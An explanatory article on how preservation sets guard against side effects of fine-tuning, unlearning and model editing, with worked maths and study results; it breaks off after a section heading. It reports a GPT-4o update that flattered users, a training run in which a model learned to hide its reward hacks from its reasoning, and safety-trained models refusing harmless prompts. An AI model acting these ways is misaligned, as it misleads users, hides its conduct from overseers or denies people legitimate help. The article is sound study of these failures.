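# Choosing preservation sets so that model edits spare unlisted behaviours

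## What is a preservation set, and why can it miss damage?

Developers often change a large language model after its main training. They may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples), make it unlearn something, or correct a fact by directly editing its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Each of these deliberate changes is an intervention, and the behaviour or knowledge that the developer means to change is its target. Side effects are hard to avoid because the same parameters affect many behaviours.

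To limit the side effects, developers usually choose a preservation set, a collection of prompts or behaviours that the intervention must leave unchanged. Unlearning researchers call it a retain set and pair it with a forget set, which holds examples of the target.

A developer might fine-tune a chat model to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. The target is the model's response to those requests. The developer wants to keep everything else, including arithmetic, coding, general knowledge and a willingness to answer harmless chemistry questions. The preservation set might hold a few hundred prompts on mathematics, code and history, but none on writing in Welsh or admitting ignorance. These are unlisted behaviours, which are worth keeping but not represented in the set. If fine-tuning makes the model worse at them, that is damage, which the developer could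 measure as a rise in loss (the model's error score on a prompt), a fall in accuracy or a difference in output. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this case on two open models in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. Their preservation data consist of several small datasets, each meant to represent one facet of general ability, such as reasoning, coding or truthfulness. They define the alignment tax as the model's score on a general evaluation suite before safety training minus its score afterwards.

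Whether a preservation set leaves anything unlisted depends on where it comes from. In unlearning for privacy, the retain set is by definition all of the training data except the forget set, so every training example is in one of the two. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that work on removing dangerous capabilities uses the term differently. There the retain set is a curated collection of examples that show the desired capabilities, and it need not come from the training data. Safety fine-tuning also relies on curated collections. Such a set is a sample, and often a small one. *CURaTE* (2026), which presents an unlearning method that uses no retain data, lists retain sets of between 150 and 3,800 examples for four benchmarks. If Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) are right in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that what a model should retain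 "cannot be enumerated", a complete list is impossible even in principle.

### Three uses of the set

Many developers use the set in training. They either mix the preserved prompts, with good answers, into the fine-tuning data, which is called replay, or add a penalty that grows as the model's outputs on those prompts change. Lee and colleagues describe three unlearning methods of this sort. Two add the ordinary prediction loss on the preserved examples, and the third penalises changes in the model's internal activations. *CALIBURN* (2026) describes a widely used alternative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's outputs before and after unlearning. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The choice affects what counts as damage, because KL divergence favours the model's old answer even where it was wrong, while prediction loss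 favours the right one.

The set can also act as a hard constraint on the update. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) frames knowledge editing as maximising the edit's success while keeping the change in loss on a reference dataset within a small tolerance. Unlike a penalty, which allows some damage if the gain on the target is large enough, a constraint forbids any damage beyond the tolerance. A common way to enforce such a constraint is null-space projection, which removes from the update every component that would affect the reference directions.

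Finally, developers use the set as a test after the change, comparing the old and new models' responses to the same prompts. This test can miss damage. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good before release, and a small trial with real users also looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and withdrew it within days.

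Anthropic's evaluation suite for its coding tool Claude Code had the same weakness. According to InfoQ (2026), the suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. A change to the prompt, rather than to the model's weights, caused the drop, so it was not an intervention in the strict sense.

### The general objective

Most of the training methods fit one formula. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the prompts in the preservation set. The developer looks for parameters that minimise

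$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i; \theta).$$

The first term is the target loss, which in the running case is high when the model complies with dangerous requests and low when it refuses them. In the second term, $d(x_i; \theta)$ is the damage on prompt $x_i$, in whichever measure the developer has chosen, and $\lambda$ sets how much the average damage counts against progress on the target. *BLUR* (2025) gives this as the typical form of language-model unlearning, with the prediction loss on the retain data in the second term.

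Choosing $\lambda$ can be difficult. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) reports an attempt to remove a reasoning model's skills in counting and probability, geometry, and number theory. With no retain term, the model lost these skills but also dropped more than ten points on other mathematics. With a retain term strong enough to preserve the other scores, the model still solved 44 of the 150 target problems, compared with 45 before.

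A preservation set that includes behaviours very close to the target can protect part of the target, even when preservation is enforced as a hard constraint. In experiments on an image classifier, *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) first held the loss fixed only on classes far from the target. When the constraint also covered the adjacent classes, forgetting became worse, and accuracy on the images to be forgotten rose to 7.13% in training and 5.00% in testing.

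The formula sums over listed prompts only, so it does not penalise damage to unlisted behaviours during training. It also takes an average, which can hide severe damage to a few prompts. Suppose the loss stays the same on 95 of 100 listed prompts and rises by 1.0 on each of the other five. The average damage is then 0.05, which a developer might well accept, although the model has become much worse at whatever those five prompts have in common.

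### What a small update does to a behaviour

How an update affects a given behaviour is easiest to see when the update is small. Let $D$ be the update, the list of changes to all the parameters. Let $g(x)$ be the behaviour gradient for prompt $x$, the vector showing how the loss on $x$ responds to a small change in each parameter. To first order, the loss changes by the inner product of the two:

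$$\Delta L(x) \approx g(x) \cdot D.$$

To first order, the change in a behaviour's loss is the sum of each parameter's change multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to that parameter. A positive sum means the loss rises and the behaviour gets worse. If the sum is zero, the behaviour is safe to first order, even though the parameters have moved.

A model with two parameters shows how a preservation set can miss damage. The listed behaviour has gradient (1, 0), so its loss depends only on the first parameter. An unlisted behaviour has gradient (0, 1), so its loss depends only on the second. An update of (0, 0.5) leaves the listed behaviour's loss unchanged but, to first order, raises the unlisted behaviour's loss by 0.5.

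| Behaviour | Gradient | Calculation | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | (1, 0) | 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.5 | 0 |
| Unlisted | (0, 1) | 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |

To first order, the update does not damage the behaviour in the preservation set, so the set shows no damage even though the update has its full effect on the unlisted behaviour.

The constraint itself can produce an update like this. Suppose that the target loss falls equally fast along both parameters, with gradient (−1, −1). Unconstrained training might then take the step (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the target loss by 1.0 and raises the loss on each of the two behaviours by 0.5. A constraint that protects the listed behaviour removes the first component and leaves (0, 0.5), which lowers the target loss by only 0.5. If the developer trains on until the target has improved as much as before, the update becomes (0, 1), and the loss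 on the unlisted behaviour rises by 1.0, twice as much as without the constraint. The constraint has shifted the damage from the listed behaviour to one that nobody is measuring. Real models have billions of parameters and far more harmless directions available, so the shift need not be as large, but nothing in the constraint prevents it.

A preservation set also protects some unlisted behaviours. A behaviour with gradient (2, 0), for example, would be as safe as the listed one because its gradient points the same way. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the retain losses stay unchanged to first order if and only if the update is orthogonal to the subspace spanned by the retain gradients, which contains every direction that combinations of those gradients can form. The paper measures angles in a way that allows for the optimiser's rescaling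 of each step. An unlisted behaviour is therefore also safe if its gradient lies in that subspace, but the update can still affect it through any part of its gradient that lies outside.

The condition applies to each listed loss separately, which is stricter than holding only their average steady. If two listed losses have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), an update of (0.5, 0) raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5, so the average stays the same even though the first behaviour gets worse.

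### Why KL divergence behaves differently

The inner product gives the first-order change in a loss, which an edit can raise or lower. KL divergence from the old model is never negative and is zero when the two models give identical outputs, so it is at its minimum before the edit, where its slope is zero. Its first-order term is therefore zero for every prompt, and the leading term is quadratic in the size of the edit.

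Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, a method for making many edits in sequence, work through the derivation. The slope of the divergence at zero change equals minus the sum, over all possible outputs, of the slopes of their probabilities. Those probabilities always add up to one, and the slope of a constant is zero. Taking the second derivative gives the Fisher information matrix $F$, so that for small updates

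$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} D^{\top} F D.$$

For a given prompt, $F$ is an average over the old model's possible outputs, weighted by their probability. Each output contributes the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by that gradient's transpose. $F$ measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small update in each direction. Yang and colleagues measure the divergence from the old model to the new one, while *CALIBURN* measures it from the new model to the old. Both divergences have the same curvature at zero update, so the choice matters only for larger updates.

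If, in the earlier two-parameter model, the listed behaviour's Fisher matrix has a 1 in the diagonal entry for the first parameter and zeros elsewhere, and the unlisted behaviour's has its only 1 in the entry for the second, then the update (0, 0.5) gives a divergence of 0 on the listed behaviour and ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 on the unlisted one. Halving the update halves the first-order change in the unlisted loss, from 0.5 to 0.25, but cuts the divergence to a quarter, about 0.031.

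A KL penalty has no effect on the first training step because its gradient is zero there, and it resists change only after the model has started to move. Changing the measure does not remove the blind spot. The Fisher matrix averaged over the preservation set has zero curvature in any direction that leaves the outputs on every listed prompt unchanged, so the penalty does not restrict movement in those directions.

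An ordinary loss also becomes quadratic if the old model is already at a minimum of the loss on the preservation set. Ikram and colleagues note that this rarely holds for language models, because training usually stops before it converges. They therefore subtract the linear part, using a Bregman divergence. The resulting curvature is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for standard language models trained on prediction loss.

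### Three reasons for a miss

When an edit damages a behaviour despite a preservation set, the fault may be in how candidates were collected, how the set was chosen from them, or how the chosen ones were protected. Each fault has a different remedy, so it helps to identify which one caused the damage.

**The behaviour was absent from the candidate pool.** The candidate pool is the larger collection of prompts from which the developer selects the preservation set. If the pool consists of English exam questions, no selection rule will pick a prompt that shows how the model responds to a grieving user. The developer has to widen the pool or look for damage in another way. Pools also go out of date as people find new uses for a model. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less often a year earlier.

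**The behaviour was in the pool, but the developer did not select it.** Developers have to select because preservation data take time and money. In one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, safety fine-tuning alone took 1 hour 49 minutes and 3.97 million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), while mixing in 10,000 general examples raised this to 4 hours 5 minutes and 25.21 million tokens. A smaller selection takes less time and money but also covers less. When Sun and colleagues protected only a direction for helpfulness, truthfulness got little protection. The missing sycophancy test is probably another example. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made that work part of its release process.

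An edit can damage a behaviour even when the developer included it in the preservation set, because the constraint may be too weak. The editing method AlphaEdit, for example, is supposed to protect existing knowledge by null-space projection. Yang and colleagues found that on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under the default settings, its projector was almost the identity matrix, so it left nearly every update unchanged. Switching the projector off made little difference to the results over the working range of settings. Most of the preservation came from a separate term that limits the overall size of the update.

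A constraint can also restrict the wrong quantity. Ikram and colleagues found that several editing methods scored well when the evaluation gave the model the correct answer so far and scored only the next word. The same methods did poorly when the model had to write answers unaided, partly because the edits had damaged its general abilities.

Protection can also fail because the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the old parameters. Suppose the listed behaviour's loss is really $a + b^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes in the two parameters. Its gradient at the start is (1, 0), as before, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss for the update (0, 0.5) is still zero. The true change is 0.25. For an update a tenth of the size, it would be 0.0025, small enough to ignore.

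In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) studied models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each protected fact, they tracked the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong answer. A first-order model predicted how small test changes to the parameters would move that gap, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But five preregistered predictions about forgetting over a whole fine-tuning run failed on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting one fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than the largest change for which they had validated the first-order model.

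Local measurements can still identify some facts that a model is unlikely to forget. Su and Zhang also derived a bound on the chance of forgetting each fact, which allows for how much the measured sensitivities drift during the run. Using this bound, they could certify only 23.8% of the eligible facts as safe, but the models forgot none of those in 34,256 pairings of a fact with a test run.

A developer can detect this last kind of failure by measuring the listed behaviours again after the intervention, as long as the measurement resembles real use. This check won't reveal damage to behaviours that were never listed.

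## What has safety fine-tuning damaged?

Researchers knew before reasoning models existed that alignment training could reduce a model's capabilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of this "alignment tax" to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI reduced these losses by simultaneously training on some of the original pretraining text, which was in effect a preservation set.

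Recent work has focused on large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Some of the losses in these models are much larger.

### Reasoning

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how trying to restore a reasoning model's safety affected its reasoning. The model was s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had made it by training an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on worked solutions to hard problems, which improved its reasoning but damaged its safety. On 1,000 harmful test questions, the chat model gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time and the reasoning model 60.4%.

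Huang and colleagues trained all the model's parameters on one of two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions and example responses, going through the data five times. In DirectRefusal, every response has the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, each refusal follows long reasoning about the request, written by a larger model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. Training on eight H200 chips took about 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain.

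They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). A moderation model classified each answer to the harmful questions as harmful or not. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
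| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 30.9 points. The model then reasoned worse than the chat model it came from, so ten minutes of safety training had more than undone the gains from reasoning training.

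SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average score by 7.1 points. This smaller loss is less certain because AIME24 has only 30 problems. The model solved nine of them instead of twelve, a fall from 40% to 30%, and those three problems account for almost half of the drop in the average.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model, with GPQA as the only reasoning test. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1.0 point, but it also improved that model's safety less, reducing harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8.1 points, and that model's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

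These experiments didn't list reasoning, or any other behaviour, to be preserved. Neither dataset contained a mathematics problem or a harmless question, and nothing in the training penalised changes to other behaviour. The study therefore measures the damage from safety training with no preservation set, and can't show which behaviours a reasonable set would have missed. It also covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Huang and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that a grader scores highly, would have the same effect.

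### Safety training or unfamiliar data?

Huang and colleagues suggested that SafeChain did little damage to the DeepSeek model because the training examples came from a related model and were close to what the DeepSeek model would have written itself. Perhaps the damage comes less from learning to refuse than from imitating text unlike the model's own.

Xie and colleagues tested this idea in February 2026. Before training a model, they asked it to reword the reasoning and the answer in each safety example separately. They kept the original text if the rewording ran past 5,000 tokens or if the model commented on the task instead of doing it. They then trained the model in the usual way on the resulting examples, which still taught refusal but were mostly in the model's own words.

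Their main experiments used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the earlier study, and three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. The first was DirectRefusal. In the second, STAR-1, the reasoning refers to written safety policies. In the third, R1-ACT, the reasoning follows a fixed sequence of steps to assess whether a request is harmful. The reasoning score below is the average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The safety score is the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier, with some manual checking, judged safe.

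| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safety, original wording | Safety, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Before any safety training, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety. Rewording the training data recovered about three quarters of the reasoning loss with DirectRefusal and more than half with R1-ACT, but only a fifth with STAR-1. On the 32-billion-parameter model, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning score from 68.4 to 47.0 in its original wording and to 60.1 when reworded. Unfamiliar text seems to explain much of the reasoning loss in these experiments, but even the reworded data lowered the smaller model's score by between 9 and 16 points.

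Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of unfamiliar text. When they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the model's solutions to mathematics problems grew less similar to its earlier ones. When they held the total at 600 and raised the share of reworded examples from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The direction is clear, but the exact numbers may not be reliable, because both experiments appear to include a run on 600 original examples, which scored 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other.

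Rewording may do more than make the text familiar to the model. In DirectRefusal, it replaces a single line, repeated a thousand times, with many different and probably longer thoughts. The original dataset might damage the model by teaching it to stop thinking early. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training on equally long and varied text from a different model.

Some of the scores also make it unclear what the training damaged. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and the model scored 25.8% after DirectRefusal and 24.7% after R1-ACT. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, it scored only 4.3% after R1-ACT, well below chance. A model that had only forgotten the material should do no worse than chance, so this score suggests that the model often gave no usable answer, perhaps because it refused, stopped early or ran out of tokens. If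 so, part of the apparent loss in reasoning comes from refusing to answer or failing to finish, and a developer would need different prompts in the preservation set to prevent it.

As in the earlier study, the training data included no mathematics or science problems to preserve reasoning.

### Safety training at little cost

The same paper includes a case with no measured loss of reasoning. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on the reworded DirectRefusal data using QLoRA, which saves memory by freezing the model's original parameters and training a small number of added ones. The safety score rose from 38.3 to 98.7, while the reasoning score went from 57.8 to 59.2.

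With the original wording, QLoRA also preserved reasoning, at 58.0, but the safety score stayed at 38.3. The training had apparently taught the model nothing, so there was no reason to expect damage, and a small safety tax is only useful if the training works. The successful run also used a fifth of the main experiments' learning rate, which may partly explain its success.

Reinforcement learning also tends to do less damage than the worst cases of supervised fine-tuning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several safety methods on distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained on its outputs. In the table, general ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. STAR-1 is supervised fine-tuning, and the methods below it all use reinforcement learning.

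| Safety training | General ability, 7B model | Safety, 7B model | General ability, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 44.0 | 73.4 |
| STAR-1 | 61.5 | 82.8 | 68.7 |
| TARS | 63.5 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Alpha-Align | 60.0 | 67.8 | 64.4 |
| PPO | 62.1 | 83.5 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 61.8 | 78.7 | 72.5 |
| SAVeR² | 64.8 | 92.8 | 73.8 |

The losses range from zero to nine points. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered the 7B model's score by four points here, compared with a 17-point loss in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. The models and tests were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that no safety dataset causes a fixed loss.

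SAVeR², proposed by Sun, Liu and colleagues, does include preservation data. It trains on safety prompts together with problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. At each step it compares the safety gradient with the reasoning gradient. If their inner product is negative, following the safety gradient would make reasoning worse, so the method removes the part that conflicts. Otherwise it leaves the safety gradient alone. For example, if the reasoning gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1), their inner product is −1, and the method changes the safety gradient to (0, 1).

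On the 7B model, both parts of this design raised scores modestly. The full method scored 93.1% on a mathematics test and 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Without the reasoning problems, the scores were 90.6% and 30.1%. With the problems but without the gradient correction, they were 90.6% and 32.5%.

The paper says that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, which is roughly true of the averages. But the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score fell six points from 39.8% after safety training, while its overall average fell by only 0.7. The training data included coding problems, so coding was a listed behaviour. If the drop is more than noise, the protection was too weak. The gradient correction uses a single combined gradient for all the reasoning problems, so it can allow a loss in one subject if another gains.

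Sun, Liu and colleagues also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, and its share of safe answers on a separate safety benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%.

### Knowledge, instructions, calibration and variety

There is much less evidence about skills other than reasoning. Knowledge declined in some runs by Sun, Liu and colleagues. Alpha-Align lowered the 14B model's MMLU score from 67.7% to 51.1%, while PPO raised it to 69.6%. However, MMLU tests reasoning as well as factual recall. Factual recall also declined in the baselines of Sun, Zhang and colleagues.

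In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both recall and instruction following, though they intervened during pretraining rather than fine-tuning. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. All the models then received the same fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without these documents chose the misaligned option in 34% of test scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained with them.

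Average capability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the documents were added. Instruction following hardly changed, with scores of 61% or 62% compared with 62% for the ordinary model. Recall of obscure facts also looked stable, at 10% or 11% compared with 11%, but this is weak evidence of preservation because a score that low has little room to fall.

Other scores changed more than the average did. When the documents were present throughout training, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense. When Tice and colleagues added them only near the end, those scores held up better, but MMLU fell from 53% to 47%. They point out that the makers of the pretraining corpus had tuned it heavily on these same tests, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. They could also run each kind of training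 only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

The other 99% of the training text was ordinary material from the web and other sources, which works like a very large preservation set. The damaged skills can therefore hardly be called unlisted here.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed that post-training made the model less well calibrated, but safety was only one of several purposes of that training. Huang and colleagues scored only accuracy and harmfulness, so their results don't show whether the models that made more mistakes also became less confident.

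Related evidence comes from training for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which reasoning models had trouble recognising unanswerable questions more often than other models did. A preservation set containing only questions with known answers would not test for this problem.

Safety training can also make a model's responses more uniform. Xie and colleagues trained models on DirectRefusal and STAR-1, then read their responses to harmless requests. The models relied heavily on stock phrases from the safety data, such as "I should not answer this question". On these requests, the phrases caused harm beyond making the text repetitive.

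### Willingness to answer harmless requests

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. XSTest, a common test of this, includes questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. s1.1-7B answered all of the harmless XSTest prompts before safety training, but about half after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1.

Very little data can cause this damage. Xie and colleagues trained the model on ten examples from one dataset at a time. Its safety score rose from 38.3 to between 88 and 98, but it answered only 52% of the harmless prompts after training on DirectRefusal, 44% after R1-ACT and 30% after STAR-1.

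The R1-ACT result suggests that including harmless requests in the training data helped the model keep answering them. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests. The full dataset of 959 examples also includes harmless requests, for which the model concludes that it may answer. After training on the full dataset, the model answered 81% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The full dataset is also larger, but size alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because going from 10 to 1,000 examples of DirectRefusal, which has no harmless requests, made almost no difference.

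In a closer comparison, Sun, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with SAVeR² twice, once without harmless prompts and once with prompts from FalseReject, a dataset of harmless prompts that look dangerous. They measured how often each version refused harmless prompts from XSTest and two other tests. All figures in the table are percentages. Lower is better for refusals, and higher is better for safety.

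| Model | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OKTest | Refusals, FalseReject | Average refusals | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 30 | 24 | 51 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61 | 44 | 89 | 64.7 | 97.1 |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 42 | 36 | 65 | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 10 | 18 | 39 | 22.3 | 96.1 |

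This is the clearest case of damage to a behaviour that the developers left out of the preservation data. For the version without harmless prompts, that data included problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects to protect general ability. This version's safety scores match those of the paper's main 7B model, which lost only 0.7 points of general ability. So a model that looked almost undamaged on standard tests refused nearly half of the harmless prompts.

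Adding harmless prompts cut the refusals by more than half and lowered safety by about three points. The added prompts came from FalseReject, but refusals also fell by 32 points on XSTest and 18 on OKTest, so the protection extended to similar prompts from other sources. It was still incomplete, because the model refused almost five times as often as it had before safety training.

SafeChain shows the opposite pattern. It caused no extra refusals, but it also did little for safety.

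These tests probably miss some of the harm to professional users. A content moderator has to quote hate speech, a security analyst has to examine malicious code, and a doctor may need to ask about lethal doses. Almost every legitimate request in such work contains alarming words, often in long documents. XSTest consists of short, self-contained questions, so a low refusal rate on it doesn't show that a model is still useful for those jobs.

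Researchers also disagree about which refusals count as damage. Huang and colleagues include a request for the "f word" in Spanish among their examples of harmful questions. The original reasoning model answered correctly. After fine-tuning with SafeChain it answered incorrectly, and after fine-tuning with DirectRefusal it refused. Huang and colleagues count the refusal as a success, although someone learning Spanish might not.

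### Two cases from developers

In each of the two cases below, a company described damage from its own training. The usual measurements were misleading in both, though neither was an experiment on safety fine-tuning.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it had made the model sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

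OpenAI also used the same ratings as one of the measures in its trial with a small group of users before release. If people tend to reward flattery, a trial that relies on their approval will make a flattering model look better. The safety evaluations that could block a launch didn't catch the problem either, because they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

No release test covered sycophancy, so OpenAI's account gives no score for it before and after the update. The main reward signal had offered some protection against sycophancy during training until the other changes weakened that signal. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behavioural problems can block a launch even when it cannot measure them precisely.

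Google's case concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

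During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which supports the view that the penalty had made the model stop mentioning it. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

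The penalty acted directly on the model's reasoning and made the model less open about what it was doing. The damage was therefore not a side effect on a behaviour the developers had forgotten to list. A test that counted mentions of hacking would have recorded this damage as an improvement. The testers could detect it only by comparing what the model wrote with what its solutions did.

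## Does the choice of reference data matter?

Most experiments on safety training change several things at once, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the preservation data alone. That effect is easier to isolate in knowledge editing, where two widely used methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, compress the whole preservation set into one matrix per layer. Researchers can replace those matrices with ones computed from different data, keep everything else the same, and test which abilities the model keeps.

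### How MEMIT and AlphaEdit use reference text

Each layer of a language model contains a block that ends by multiplying a vector of activations, called the key, by a weight matrix $W$. Meng and colleagues, who introduced the editor ROME in 2022 and its successor MEMIT in 2023, treat this multiplication as a lookup in which the key $k$ represents the subject of the text, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the product $Wk$ carries facts about it. To change the tower's location to Rome in the model, the editor finds a product that would make the model answer "Rome", then changes $W$ so that the same key gives that product.

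Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the facts to edit, and let $R$ be the gap between the products the editor wants and the present ones. Let $K_0$ hold keys collected from reference text. MEMIT chooses the update $D$, here a matrix of changes to $W$, that minimises

$$\lVert D K_1 - R\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert D K_0\rVert^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the edits succeed. The second adds up the squared changes in the layer's output over the reference text. Setting the derivative to zero gives

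$$D = R K_1^{\top}\left(K_1K_1^{\top} + \lambda C\right)^{-1}, \qquad C = K_0K_0^{\top}.$$

$C$ is the key covariance up to division by the number of keys, which $\lambda$ can absorb. The reference text affects the update only through $C$, so two collections of text with the same $C$ produce the same edit, even if their subjects differ.

Suppose a layer has two activations and one output. The reference text uses the first activation much more than the second, so $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new fact has the key (1, 1), and the edit must raise its output by 1. Of the updates that do this, (0.1, 0.9) has the smallest penalty, because it puts most of the change on the activation that the reference text uses less. If computer code uses only the second activation, its key is (0, 1) and its output changes by 0.9. If the reference text used both activations equally, the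 update with the smallest penalty would be (0.5, 0.5), and the output on code would change by only 0.5. MEMIT's own update points in the same direction but is shorter, because its penalty lets the edit raise the output by less than 1.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the penalty with null-space projection. It splits $C$ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that shows how strongly the reference text uses it, and closes every direction whose eigenvalue exceeds a threshold. A projection matrix $P$ keeps the rest, and the update becomes

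$$D = R K_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + \mu I\right)^{-1}.$$

$K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, and $\mu$ limits the size of the update. Here $C$ affects the update only through $P$. In the example, if the edit can't use the first direction, it must lie entirely along the second, which changes the output on code by up to 1.0.

The usual source for $C$ is Wikipedia. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a convention that later editing methods inherited from ROME and MEMIT. Wikipedia probably seemed a natural choice because the facts in editing benchmarks are also encyclopedic. The standard test for side effects checks neighbouring facts of the same kind, so it can't detect whether an edited model has lost the ability to do arithmetic.

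### Replacing Wikipedia with the model's own text

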